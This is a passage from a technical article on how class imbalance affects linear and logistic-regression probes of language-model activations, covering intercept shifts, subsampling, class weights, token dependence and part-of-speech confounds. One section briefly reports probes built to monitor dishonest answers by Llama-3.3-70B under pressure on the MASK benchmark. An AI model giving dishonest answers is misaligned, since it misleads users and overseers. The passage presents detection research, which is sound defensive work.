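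No choice of score makes up for a shortage of positive tokens. Another of Gupta and Buscaldi's test sets, with answers from the larger model Mistral-7B, had 57 onsets among 11,914 tokens. A recall of 0.2 measured on 57 tokens has a standard error of about 0.05, however many reference tokens there are. They use this set to show that a smaller outside model can detect Mistral's onsets at least as well as Mistral's own activations can, with best PR-AUCs of 0.242 for the outside model and 0.221 for Mistral's activations. They call the evidence preliminary, which seems right.

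### The intercept of a logistic regression probe

Class sizes can also affect the fitted probe. For the difference of means, they affect only how noisy the two averages are. But logistic regression estimates the probability that a token is positive, which depends on how many of the tokens are positive.

For a token with activation h, logistic regression assumes that

log [P(positive | h) / P(reference | h)] = w·h + b

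where b is the constant, or intercept, and w is often called the slope. By Bayes' rule, the left side is also equal to

log [p(h | positive) / p(h | reference)] + log (n₁ / n₀)

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of positive and reference tokens. The first term compares how common this activation is among positive tokens with how common it is among reference tokens. Now suppose the researcher keeps each reference token with probability r, regardless of its activation. The first term doesn't change, because the remaining reference tokens are still a fair sample. In the second term, n₀ becomes r·n₀, which adds −log r. The new log-odds are therefore

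w·h + (b − log r)

If only a fraction r of the reference tokens is kept, the slope stays the same and the intercept rises by −log r. Cutting the reference tokens from 99,000 to 1,000 makes r about 0.0101, so the intercept rises by log 99, or about 4.6.

Every token's score rises by the same amount, so the ranking and AUROC don't change, but the probabilities change a lot. A token with a score of −2 has a 12% probability of being an emotion word in the full corpus, and the balanced probe would give it 93%. The balanced probe's default threshold, a score of zero or a probability of one half, corresponds to a probability of 1% in the full corpus. Applying the probe to running text without correction would therefore produce many false positives. Adding log r back to the intercept corrects the probabilities without refitting.

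### When the slope changes too

The derivation assumes that the true log-odds are a linear function of the activation, that the fit does not penalize large weights, and that there is enough data to determine w. Probes on language-model activations often violate all three assumptions.

If the true log-odds are curved, the slope of the fitted line depends on which tokens influence the fit most. In logistic regression, a token's influence on the slope depends on p(1 − p), where p is its fitted probability, so tokens near p = 0.5 have the most influence. On the full corpus, these tokens strongly resemble emotion words. On the balanced set, they are much more ordinary tokens, which had a probability of about 1% in the full-corpus fit. The two fits therefore approximate different parts of the curve and can have different slopes.

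Most researchers also add a regularisation penalty, such as λ‖w‖², to stop the weights from growing too large. How much a given λ shrinks the weights depends on how strongly the data pull against it. For a weak probe, p is close to the prevalence for every token, so the pull per token is proportional to 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.01, on the full corpus and 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, on the balanced set. Multiplying by the number of tokens gives totals of 990 and 500. Relative to the data, balancing therefore makes the same λ about twice as strong if the software sums the errors over all tokens, but about 25 times weaker if it averages them.

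The penalty affects the direction of w as well as its length. As λ becomes very large, w shrinks towards zero and its direction approaches the difference of means, μ₁ − μ₀, because this is the direction that improves the fit fastest when w is zero. A weaker penalty lets logistic regression correct for correlations between the entries of h. Changing the class sizes at a fixed λ can therefore move a probe towards or away from the difference of means, even though the model is unchanged. Choosing λ separately for each class ratio, using held-out tokens, reduces this problem.

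Too few tokens can leave logistic regression without a finite solution. If some direction separates the two classes perfectly, making w longer always improves the fit, so w grows without limit. In the 4,096 dimensions of a Llama-3-8B activation, 2,000 points are almost always separable, even if their labels are random. Reducing the corpus to 1,000 tokens per class will therefore almost always give a perfect fit, whether or not the model represents emotion. The regularization penalty, or the point at which the software stops fitting, then determines w.

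With 1,000 positive tokens and 99,000 reference tokens, the classes are no longer guaranteed to be separable, even though there are still fewer positives than dimensions. Owen (2007) explains in *Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression* that, if the data vary in every dimension, a unique finite solution exists exactly when the regions spanned by the two classes overlap. A few positives inside a large cloud of reference tokens can meet this condition. Having few positives still makes the slope noisy, but it rules out a finite solution only when the reference tokens don't surround them.

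Owen notes an exception: a finite slope is not guaranteed when a feature is either 0 or 1 and is never 1 among the positives. SAE latents, which are zero on most tokens and never negative in the usual designs, often behave like this. If a latent is active on determiners and on no emotion words, making its weight more negative always improves the fit. An unpenalised probe could therefore put unlimited weight on whether a token is a determiner.

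### Owen's limit

Owen also proved that if the number of positives stays fixed while the number of reference cases, N, grows without limit, then under mild conditions the intercept falls like −log N and the slope approaches a finite limit. That limit depends on the positives only through their mean.

The reason is visible in the quantity that logistic regression maximises. Writing s for a token's score w·h + b, this is

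(sum of s over positive tokens) − (sum of log(1 + eˢ) over all tokens)

As N grows, b falls and eˢ becomes tiny, so log(1 + eˢ) is almost equal to eˢ. The positive tokens' share of the second sum becomes negligible, so they affect the fit only through the first sum, which equals n(w·x̄ + b), where n is their number and x̄ is their mean activation. Any two sets of n positive tokens with the same mean would therefore give the same slope.

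Maximising what remains gives Owen's condition for w. If each reference token gets a weight proportional to e raised to the power w·h, their weighted mean must equal x̄. In other words, the slope is whatever it takes to shift the reference tokens' mean onto the positive tokens' mean. If the reference activations have a normal distribution with mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀, the solution is

w = Σ₀⁻¹(x̄ − μ₀)

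This is the difference of means, corrected for the spread and correlations of the reference tokens. The spread of the positive tokens has no effect.

Owen tested this with one positive at x = 1 and N evenly spaced points from a standard normal distribution. The formula predicts a slope of 1.

| N | Intercept | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −3.19 | 1.5746 |
| 100 | −5.15 | 1.0706 |
| 1,000 | −7.42 | 1.0108 |
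| 10,000 | −9.71 | 1.0017 |
| 100,000 | −12.01 | 1.0003 |

From 100 points onwards, each tenfold increase in N lowers the intercept by about 2.3, which is log 10.

The result fails if the reference distribution has very heavy tails, in which case the slope can go to zero. It also fails if the reference cases don't surround x̄. Owen illustrates this second failure with reference points between 0 and 1 and positives at 0.5 and 2. The positives' mean, x̄ = 1.25, lies outside the reference range, so no reweighting of the reference points can reach it, and the slope keeps growing.

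He also tried a real dataset of 29,812 chemical compounds, of which 608 were active against a drug target. Replacing all 608 with a single point at their mean changed the intercept from −3.7 to −10.1 but hardly affected the six slopes. The scores from the two fits had a correlation of 0.9999. Owen doesn't expect other methods to behave this way, and says that classification trees, for example, would change a lot.

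On very unbalanced data, a logistic regression probe learns little from the positive tokens beyond their mean, x̄, which is all that the difference of means uses from them. In the invented corpus, most of the tokens averaged to give x̄ are adjectives. If emotion adjectives, nouns and verbs form separate clusters, the mean may lie in a region with no emotion words, and the slope will mostly reflect the adjectives. Owen suggests fitting a separate regression for each cluster in such cases.

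It's less clear how close a typical probe comes to this limit. The approximation needs eˢ to be small for the positive tokens too, so the probe must give even emotion words a low probability. A good probe on 4,096 dimensions may give most emotion words a high probability, even at 99 to 1, and individual positive tokens near the boundary then still affect the slope. The chemical data had only six predictors, so its close agreement doesn't show that the approximation works for activations.

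### Counts, maxima and significance tests

Unequal samples can mislead without any classifier. Suppose a researcher lists the SAE latents that are active at least once on emotion words, lists those active at least once on reference tokens, and compares the lists. Take a latent that is active on 0.1% of all tokens, regardless of emotion. If tokens are independent, the probability that it is active at least once among 1,000 emotion words is

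1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Among 99,000 reference tokens, the probability is almost exactly 1. If all 131,072 latents of the SAE described earlier were like this, about 48,000 of them would appear only on the reference list. The researcher might conclude that emotion words use a narrower range of latents than other words, although every latent is equally common in both sets.

The same bias can hide real emotion latents. A latent that is active on 1% of emotion words and 0.001% of other tokens is a thousand times more common on emotion words. But it has a 63% chance of being active on at least one of the 99,000 reference tokens, so a search for latents that are active only on emotion words would probably discard it.

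Maxima also grow with sample size. If a score is normally distributed, its largest value is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean in 1,000 tokens and 4.4 in 99,000. Comparing the strongest activation in each set therefore favours the larger set. So does counting distinct word types, because more text contains more of them.

Significance tests have a related problem. Suppose a latent's average activation differs between the two sets by a tenth of a standard deviation. With 1,000 tokens in each set, the difference is about 2.2 standard errors. Increasing the reference set to 99,000 tokens raises this to about 3.1. The second result looks much stronger even though the effect is the same size, because the larger reference set gives a more precise estimate of the reference mean.

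Shares and averages don't grow in this way, so a researcher can compare the percentage of tokens on which a latent is active, or its average strength, between sets of any size. Both measures are still noisy in the smaller set. For example, a latent that is active on 0.1% of tokens will often be active on zero, one or two tokens in a sample of 1,000.

### An experiment with 19 class ratios

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) varied the class ratio across 113 classification datasets. Each dataset consists of short texts with a yes-or-no label, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. The probes used the activation at the last token of each text, and the main experiments used the language model Gemma-2-9B.

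They tested 19 class ratios, from 5% to 95% positives, using the same ratio in the training and test data. At each ratio they compared a toolkit of five standard methods, including logistic regression, with one that added probes on SAE latents. For each dataset they chose each toolkit's best method by validation AUROC and recorded its test AUROC. They had expected SAE latents to help when positives were rare, because a latent that already corresponds to a concept should need fewer examples.

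Adding SAE probes didn't meaningfully improve the average test score at any ratio, even though the selection procedure chose them more often at the extreme ratios. An experiment on Llama-3.1-8B also showed no meaningful average improvement.

The design avoids some of the problems described above. AUROC doesn't depend on the class ratio in the test set, so a change in that ratio can't by itself explain a change in score. Kantamneni and colleagues also chose each penalty's strength on validation data instead of using one value throughout. They selected SAE latents by the difference in average activation between the classes, which doesn't grow with sample size as a count would.

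Their experiment is good evidence that SAE probes do not solve the problem of imbalance. It compares toolkits at each ratio, so it was not designed to measure how much harm imbalance does. Its lowest prevalence, 5%, is five times that of emotion words in the invented corpus, and its examples are whole texts, not individual words. It leaves open whether a linear probe for a rare kind of token performs worse at 99 to 1, and whether to subsample, reweight or keep every reference token.

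### An unsupervised method that needs balance

Imbalance can do more serious harm to a method that doesn't use labels. Contrast-consistent search, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, looks for a direction in activation space that represents truth. It turns each question, such as "Is a cat a mammal?", into a pair of texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". Only one text in each pair is true. Without labels to identify it, the method looks for a direction along which the two texts get confident and opposite scores.

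The two texts in a pair differ in their last word, "Yes" or "No", as well as in truth, so contrast-consistent search could easily find the last word instead of truth. To prevent this, researchers subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from the activation of each one, then do the same for the "No" texts. Angsten and Hays (2023), in *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, point out that this works as intended only if "yes" is the right answer to about half the questions. If "yes" is usually right, most "Yes" texts are true, so subtracting their average removes some of the truth signal along with the effect of the word.

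Suppose a true text has +t in its activation and a false one has −t, and let q be the share of questions whose right answer is "yes". The average "Yes" text then contains (2q − 1)t, and the average "No" text contains −(2q − 1)t. After subtracting each group's average from its texts, the true and false texts in a pair differ by 4(1 − q)t if the right answer is "yes" and by 4qt if it is "no".

| Questions with the answer "yes" | Gap when "yes" is right | Gap when "no" is right |
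|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0t | 2.0t |
| 80% | 0.8t | 3.2t |
| 90% | 0.4t | 3.6t |
| 100% | 0 | no such questions |

At 90%, nine in ten questions have only a fifth of their original gap. Real activations vary from one text to another, and this variation can easily reverse such a small gap, making the false text appear truer than the true one. At 100%, no gap remains on average, and Angsten and Hays expect accuracy to fall to the 50% of random guessing.

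To test the effect of class imbalance, researchers discarded some of the questions with one of the two answers from datasets that Burns and colleagues had used. On film reviews from IMDB, both accuracy and AUROC became considerably worse once the ratio reached about 20 to 80. On RTE, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, this didn't happen until about 10 to 90. Some datasets were surprisingly robust. Prevalence alone can't lower AUROC, so where it fell, the direction or the normalised activations must have become worse.

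This happens when truth is unevenly distributed between the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts. The imbalance is easy to overlook because each question supplies one true text and one false text, so their totals are always equal. The original experiments couldn't have revealed the problem because they all used balanced questions. Balancing the questions also requires knowing the answers, which the method was supposed to do without.

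Subtracting group averages to remove a confound can cause the same problem in token-level probes. Suppose the labels come from a word list, and a researcher subtracts each word's average activation to stop the probe from recognising individual words. Every occurrence of "afraid" has the same label, so the average for "afraid" contains the whole emotion vector e, and subtracting that average removes e. The probe would then fail even if the model represented emotion well.

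## Subsampling, reweighting or keeping every reference token

A researcher with 1,000 emotion words and 99,000 reference tokens can discard most of the reference tokens, keep them all but give each one less weight, or fit the probe on the corpus unchanged. If the researcher keeps every token, the difference of means gives the same direction with or without weights, because it averages each class separately. Logistic regression can give a different probe for each of the three options. The calculations below use this invented corpus only for fitting and separate documents from the same source for testing.

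### The subsampling procedure

1. Assign whole documents to a fitting set, a validation set and a test set.
2. Count the positive tokens in the fitting documents. Call this number n₊.
3. Draw n₊ reference tokens at random, without replacement, from the fitting documents.
4. Fit the probe on the positive tokens and the drawn reference tokens. For logistic regression, choose the penalty on the validation documents.
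5. Score every token in the test documents. Record the AUROC, the recall, the false-positive rate and the fitted direction w.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with a new draw, keeping the documents and the positive tokens the same. Twenty draws are enough to estimate the spread to within about 16%.
7. Report the mean and standard deviation over the draws, the number of draws, n₊, and the prevalence in the test set.

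Step 1 can change a result substantially. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) probed pairs of near-identical examples with opposite labels. A random split put one copy in the fitting set and the other in the test set, and accuracy at one layer was 0.244, far below chance. Splitting by pair raised it to 0.56. Leakage lowered the score because the copies had opposite labels. It would more often raise the score with tokens from one sentence, which tend to share a label and a context. *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?* (2026) ran this risk by splitting 5,088 tokens from fiction at random, keeping each category's share the same on both sides but not keeping sentences or documents together.

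In step 5, the test set keeps its natural prevalence. *PRISM* (2026), a study of models that call software tools, similarly applied class weights when fitting probes but not during validation. *PRISM* chose layers by balanced accuracy because always predicting the most common class was up to 99.92% accurate on its data.

### Why one draw is not enough

A random draw of 1,000 reference tokens has the right mix only on average. The expected number of adjectives is 70, but about one draw in twenty will have fewer than 54 or more than 86. Small groups vary proportionally more. Suppose that 99 of the 99,000 reference tokens are words for bodily states, such as "hungry" and "dizzy". These words resemble emotion words, so a probe needs examples of them to learn the difference, but about 37% of draws will contain none.

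A single random subsample doesn't show how much the result depends on which examples were drawn. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) drew 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative examples once, with a fixed random seed, and fitted difference-of-means probes on 80% of them. The fixed seed makes the result reproducible. With about 4,000 training examples per class, the variation between draws may well be small, but confirming that would require more draws.

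Even several draws can leave a lot of noise. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) fitted probes on training sets of increasing size, with eight draws at each size. The gain in AUROC from one size to the next still had a standard error of 0.005 to 0.01, enough to shift by one step the size at which a probe seemed to stop improving.

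The spread over draws reflects only the choice of reference tokens, because the positive tokens and test documents are the same in every draw. Even if the spread is small, the result could change a lot with another 1,000 emotion words.

For the difference of means, averaging w over many subsamples just recovers the direction from the full corpus. Subsampling makes more sense for logistic regression on data too large to fit at once, and for software without class weights. It also suits measures that grow with sample size, such as the number of SAE latents active at least once. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) kept at most 500 tokens of each kind when comparing a signal across kinds of token.

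### What discarding reference tokens costs

Suppose that an activation's position along some fixed direction has standard deviation σ in both classes, and that tokens are independent. The standard error of the difference between the two class means is then

σ√(1/n₊ + 1/n₋)

where n₋ is the number of reference tokens. With 1,000 positive and 99,000 reference tokens, this is 0.0318σ. Cutting the reference tokens to 1,000 raises it to 0.0447σ, or by about 41%. In general, cutting the reference tokens to n₊ multiplies the standard error by

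√(2 / (1 + n₊/n₋))

which is always below √2, however many reference tokens the researcher discards. The positive tokens are the bottleneck. The full corpus is only as precise as a balanced set with 1,980 tokens in each class.

Keeping several reference tokens for each positive token recovers most of the lost precision. With four per positive token, the standard error is at most 12% higher than with an unlimited number, and with ten it is at most 5% higher.

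The √2 bound depends on the two classes having equal spread. Reference tokens include everything from commas to verbs, so they may vary more than emotion words do. If their standard deviation were twice that of emotion words, subsampling could multiply the standard error by up to √5, or about 2.2.

How much this matters for AUROC depends on how noisy the probe was to begin with. Suppose activations vary in d independent directions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, and the true class means are a distance δ apart. A difference-of-means probe then has an AUROC of roughly

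Φ(δ² / √(2(δ² + d(1/n₊ + 1/n₋))))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The term with d measures how far sampling noise tilts the fitted direction. The table uses d = 200 and δ = 3, for which a perfect direction would score 0.983.

| Positive tokens | Equal number of reference tokens | 99,000 reference tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.961 | 0.972 |
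| 1,000 | 0.981 | 0.982 |

The standard error rises by about 41% in every row, but AUROC falls by 0.06 with 10 positive tokens and by only 0.001 with 1,000. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so the exact values mean little. The pattern should hold more generally, because estimating the direction more precisely can't raise AUROC much once it is nearly right.

### Class weights

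Class weighting keeps every token but multiplies its error in the fitting objective by a weight. The usual choice for a token in class c is

n / (2n_c)

where n is the total number of tokens and n_c the number in class c. In the invented corpus, each emotion word gets a weight of 100,000 / 2,000 = 50, and each reference token gets 100,000 / 198,000, or about 0.5. Both classes then have a total weight of 50,000. They have equal influence on the fit, and the reference tokens still show the probe all their variety, including the 99 words for bodily states.

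The weighted objective equals the subsampled objective averaged over all possible draws, up to a constant factor. A random draw keeps each reference token with probability 1/99, so on average the token contributes 1/99 of its error. Weighting gives each reference token that same contribution relative to an emotion word, so the objective doesn't depend on which tokens are drawn.

Reweighting also shifts the intercept by log 99, as subsampling does, and the same correction applies. In software that adds up the errors, the weighted corpus has a total weight of 100,000, compared with 2,000 for a balanced draw, so the same penalty λ is 50 times weaker relative to the data. For a fair comparison, the researcher has to choose λ separately for each probe on validation documents.

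If some direction separates the classes perfectly and the regularization penalty is very weak, logistic regression approaches the direction with the widest gap between the classes, however the examples are weighted. The weighting matters more when the classes overlap or the penalty is strong.

*Learning to Read Out* (2026) probed the vectors that a small language model uses to produce each word in its vocabulary, testing whether they encode broad categories of meaning. For each category, the paper used every other vocabulary entry as a reference item. It weighted the classes equally and reported balanced accuracy, so the size of the reference set could not inflate the score. The main split could put "dog" in the training set and "Dog" in the test set, so the paper repeated the analysis with all forms of a word in the same set.

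### A direct test with very few positives

In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether extra negative examples help when positive ones are scarce. They had AI monitoring in mind, where a developer might have thousands of examples of good behaviour but only a few of bad behaviour.

One task was to detect spam in Enron emails, using activations from the language model Gemma-2-9b. The other was to detect dishonest answers by Llama-3.3-70B on MASK, a benchmark that puts a model under pressure to contradict what it believes. Both experiments fixed the number of positive examples and compared using an equal number of negatives with using a large number, 1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty. Each comparison used 10 random seeds. The spam probes were also tested on text messages, which were not used to fit them.

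The table gives the change from using the large number of negatives, averaged over the five probes with the highest AUROC. Recall is measured at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Test data | 1–10 positives: AUROC | 1–10 positives: recall | 50–150 positives: AUROC | 50–150 positives: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | +0.045 | +0.093 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| MASK | +0.055 | +0.034 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
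| Text messages | +0.012 | −0.031 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

Extra negatives helped clearly with up to 10 positives and hardly at all with 50 or more, at least by AUROC. By the standard-error formula, with 150 positives, discarding all but 150 of the 1,750 negatives still raises the standard error by about 36%, so the balanced probes were noisier than the others. They probably scored just as well because the extra precision no longer mattered, as in the lower rows of the earlier table.

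On text messages, AUROC rose slightly and recall fell when there were few positives, and both fell when there were more. A probe trained with a large reference set learns more about how spam differs from the other emails in that collection, and some of this may not apply to text messages.

These results are mostly consistent with the common advice to balance the classes, because the experiment compared two ways of balancing them, discarding negatives and weighting them. Weighting worked better when positives were very scarce. The linear and SAE probes used the class weights described above, so the two classes had equal total weight even with 1,750 negatives and one positive. The test sets were also half positive and half negative, so a probe couldn't score well by favouring the larger class. The results don't support fitting an unweighted probe and reporting its accuracy on unbalanced data.

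Results from the attention probes, which learn how much each token in a text should count, support the same conclusion. Tyagi and Heimersheim mention class weights only for the linear and SAE probes, and the attention probes had a lower AUROC on the spam task with the large number of negatives.

Part of the gain may come from the regularization penalty. The main results used one fixed penalty setting in software that sums errors, so the penalty gets weaker relative to the data as the total weight of the examples grows. With 10 positives, the total weight was 20 in the balanced condition and 1,760 in the unbalanced one, which made the penalty 88 times weaker relative to the data in the unbalanced condition. Tyagi and Heimersheim also ran comparisons with the penalty chosen by cross-validation, but the averages they report use the fixed setting.

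They also tried having GPT-4o-mini write new spam to make up for missing positives. Doubling the positives with this synthetic spam raised AUROC by 0.026 on average for the five best probes, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Having ten or twenty times as many positives made the probes worse, possibly because the probes began to detect GPT-4o-mini's style, which is the source confound described earlier.

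Each example in these experiments was a whole text, summarised in a single vector or score. Emails are more or less independent of one another, unlike adjacent tokens, so the 1,750 negatives provide far more separate evidence than 1,750 tokens from a few documents would.

### How hallucination detectors weight tokens

Detecting hallucinations token by token is a practical case of the same problem, because most tokens in an answer are not part of a false statement. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) labelled names, dates, citations and other specific items in long answers as supported or hallucinated. They fitted linear probes to activations, giving every token inside such an item a weight of 10 and all other tokens a weight of 1, so that easy background tokens would not dominate the fit.

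Supported items are reference tokens, but they get the same weight of 10 as hallucinated ones, so this is not class weighting. The weights raise the influence of the reference tokens that most resemble the positive ones. For emotion words, one could similarly give ordinary adjectives, nouns and verbs more weight than determiners and punctuation. Weighting those three parts of speech 10 times as heavily would reduce the other tokens' share of the reference weight in the invented corpus from 64% to 15%.

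The evaluation had the same focus, comparing hallucinated items only with supported ones and giving each item the highest score of any of its tokens. A probe that only distinguished names from ordinary words would therefore have done poorly. The linear probe on Llama-3.3-70B reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a method based on how much the meaning of the model's answers varied.

In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) weighted each class by the other class's share of the tokens. If 1% of tokens are hallucinated, they get a weight of 0.99 and the rest get 0.01, the same 99-to-1 ratio that the formula n/(2n_c) gives. On each of four mathematics benchmarks, the weighted version found hallucinated tokens better than the unweighted one. Min and colleagues held performance on correct answers at about the same level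 for both, so the gain did not come only from flagging more tokens. However, their detector is a language model with all its parameters trainable, and a linear probe on fixed activations might respond differently.

Weighting also changes what the default threshold of 0.5 means. In *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*, Itkin (2026) built detectors that used text features, not activations. In the data, 5.6% of answer tokens were hallucinated, and these were given a weight of about 17. The best design had an AUROC of 0.84 but an F1 of only about 0.24 at a threshold of 0.5. With that weight, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a real probability of about 5.6%, so the detector flags any token that is more likely than average to be hallucinated. This probably explains some of the low F1, and choosing the threshold on validation data would avoid this problem.

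### Dependence between tokens

The standard errors so far assume that tokens are independent. Itkin found that hallucination labels are far from independent. The probability that a token was hallucinated was 0.902 if the previous token was hallucinated and 0.006 if it was correct. Emotion words rarely come in unbroken runs, but words in the same document share a topic, an author and much of their context, and their activations reflect this.

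The usual correction is the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of tokens per document and ρ is the intraclass correlation, which measures how alike tokens from the same document are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than tokens from different documents, and 1 if they are identical. Dividing the number of tokens by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With 20 tokens per document and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so 1,000 tokens carry the information of about 208 independent ones.

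Real data can be just as dependent. *Who Gets Named* (2026) collected 20 answers from language models to each of 120 prompts and measured an intraclass correlation of 0.258, so the 2,400 answers had an effective sample size of about 407.

Dependence between tokens also reduces how much information is lost by discarding reference tokens. Suppose the 99,000 reference tokens come from 500 documents, 198 from each, with ρ = 0.2. Their design effect is 40.4, so they are equivalent to about 2,450 independent tokens. A random 1,000 of them includes only about two from each document, which gives a design effect of about 1.4 and an effective size of about 714. Keeping the other 98,000 tokens therefore multiplies the effective size by only 3.4, although it multiplies the number of tokens by 99. Adding tokens from new documents would increase the effective size more than adding tokens from the same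 ones.

A corpus's effective sample size depends on what is being estimated. In *The Exceedance Design Effect*, Noonan (2026) estimated cutoffs for the scores that a name-finding model gave to sentences in news articles. About 1,000 sentences, drawn as whole documents, were as informative as about 217 independent sentences for locating the median and 621 for locating the 95th percentile. The effective sample size at a cutoff depends on how strongly sentences in the same document tend to fall on the same side of it, and this tendency differed between the two levels. A probe's false-positive rate can therefore have a different effective sample size at a strict threshold than at a loose one.

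When documents differ in length, the plain average for m is too small, because long documents contribute more pairs of related tokens. Each document should be weighted by its length instead. In Noonan's articles, the weighted average was 26.4 sentences and the plain average was 14.8.

The correction can also be too large. If each document supplies the same share of the positive tokens as of the reference tokens, whatever its tokens have in common cancels in w. *Who Gets Named* had a similar structure, since all four of its models answered every prompt. It notes that sharing prompts made comparisons between models more precise, so the usual design effect would have corrected in the wrong direction.

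Resampling whole documents handles both cases without an estimate of ρ. To measure uncertainty in a probe's test score, the researcher keeps the probe fixed and draws test documents at random with replacement until there are as many as before. Each draw of a document adds all its positive and reference tokens to the sample. The researcher recomputes the AUROC and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results gives an approximate 95% interval. *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026) used this method with 10,000 repetitions to compare search systems. To include uncertainty in the fitted probe, the researcher also resamples the fitting documents and refits the probe each time.

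Resampling individual tokens would give intervals that are too narrow. In *Who Gets Named*, resampling answers instead of prompts made some intervals about a third too narrow. Resampling documents is also limited when there are few of them. If all the emotion verbs come from three diaries, we can't learn much about emotion verbs in other diaries with any method.

### How much data a probe needs

Different probes need different numbers of tokens. In *On the data requirements of probing*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that common probing datasets ranged from hundreds of examples to more than 100,000. They proposed choosing a dataset size based on the difference a researcher wants to detect, and tested this by comparing pairs of probes.

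The more useful part of this work is its power analysis, which repeatedly samples test items, checks whether two probes differ significantly on each sample, and counts how often they do. The aim is to detect a real difference at least 80% of the time. In one comparison, probes classified sentences as past or present tense using vectors from either BERT or GloVe, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector. A sample of 1,024 test sentences was too small to distinguish the BERT probe from the GloVe probe, but 4,096 were enough. A token-level version should sample documents, for the reasons above.

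Zhu and colleagues also used a theoretical bound to recommend the number of fitting examples, but such a bound is no guide to how many tokens to collect. For the same comparison, the bound gave between 158,315 and 4.6 million examples, depending on the pilot sample, although 16,384 were enough in practice. The paper also makes a mistake in counting the possible probes, which the bound depends on. D + 1 weights with 2³² possible values each can combine in (2³²)^(D+1) ways, but the paper uses 2³² × (D + 1). Correcting this in its example with 4,096 dimensions raises the requirement from about 40,000 examples to about 73 million.

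Learning curves suggest that far fewer training examples can be enough. Checkervarty fitted probes on 10 to 590 synthetic conversations, half positive and half negative, and tested them on several kinds of real and constructed conversations. On Gemma-3-27B, probes for high-stakes situations and for harmful replies were within a few hundredths of their best AUROC with 80 or more training conversations. Probes that detected whether a reply followed the user's instructions needed several hundred.

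The difference came mainly from how much examples of one kind helped with other kinds. When the fitting and test conversations were of the same kind, probes for all three concepts made half of their total improvement within 7 to 17 examples. High-stakes examples of one kind also improved the probe on other kinds, so a mixed set worked almost as well. For instruction following, a mixed set had to be about five times larger than a set matching the test conversations.

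Checkervarty suggests estimating this in advance. The researcher fits a probe on one kind of example, tests it on the others, and calls the resulting AUROC T. With K kinds, a mixed set has to be larger than a set of the right kind by a factor of about

1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

The factor is 1 when the kinds are interchangeable (T = 1) and K when examples of one kind give no information about the others (T = 0.5). The formula was within a factor of two of the measured value on 12 of 14 test sets with real examples and 8 of 13 with generated ones. It is a rough guide based on three concepts and whole conversations, and nobody has shown that the same numbers apply to tokens.

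The idea is still useful for planning a token-level study, because a large total of positive tokens can include too few of one kind. The invented corpus has 1,000 emotion words, but only 100 are verbs. If training on emotion adjectives does little to help a probe detect emotion verbs, how well it can learn the verbs depends on those 100 examples. At 20 verbs per document with ρ = 0.2, they would be equivalent to only about 21 independent examples.

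## Part-of-speech information in activations

In the invented corpus, the difference of means had a large grammatical component, and neither subsampling nor class weights removed it. That component is a problem only if real activations encode part of speech in a form that a linear probe can use. There is strong evidence that they do, from small and large models, early and late layers, and both activations and SAE latents.

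### Reading part of speech from Llama-3-8B

Bondielli and colleagues tested this on the GUM treebank, which contains 14,353 English sentences from academic writing, blogs, news, legal texts and other genres. Each of its 252,284 words and punctuation marks has a gold tag, a reference label rather than a tagging program's raw output. They took activations from layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, close to the model's output, and converted them to SAE latents. For each of the 17 tags, they fitted a logistic regression probe to separate tokens with that tag from all other tokens. Balanced class weights kept the larger class from dominating the fit. This matters for rare tags such as the one for symbols, which covers under 0.2% of the tokens.

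The probes had a high F1 for most tags on held-out tokens. Punctuation and the closed classes were easiest to recognise, and nouns and verbs had the highest F1 among the open classes. F1 was lowest for symbols and X, the tag for tokens that fit no other category.

The next table compares the latents with the activations they came from and with the input embeddings, the vectors that tokens start with. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the 17 tags, so rare tags count as much as common ones.

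| Input to the probe | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents, layer 30 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Activations, layer 30 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Input embeddings | 0.88 | 0.78 |

The paper's table gives a macro F1 of 0.78 for SAE latents. One sentence in the paper gives 0.97, which must be a mistake, because a control probe with random tags for each word form had a macro F1 of 0.42 and the paper reports a gap of 34 to 37 points between the two scores.

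A probe on input embeddings can't use context, because an embedding depends only on its token. It still reaches 88% accuracy because most English words nearly always have the same part of speech. At layer 30, where activations also reflect context, accuracy is 92%, which means a third fewer errors. The score for SAE latents is no higher than the score for embeddings, so by itself it isn't evidence that the latents represent grammar beyond the word's form. The source of the information makes little difference to someone looking for emotion words, because a probe can use part of speech whether it comes from the word or from the sentence.

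### How many latents a part of speech needs

Bondielli and colleagues also asked whether each part of speech has its own latent. For each tag, they ranked the latents by their weight in the probe and counted how many of the top latents were needed for at least one to be active on 95% of the tokens with that tag. The table shows this count for six tags, calculated from percentages in the paper.

| Tag | Latents needed to cover 95% of tokens | Latents with a non-zero weight |
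|---|---|---|
| Coordinating conjunction | 4 | 645 |
| Determiner | 11 | 2,647 |
| Adposition | 16 | 6,511 |
| Noun | 34 | 10,043 |
| Verb | 52 | 7,404 |
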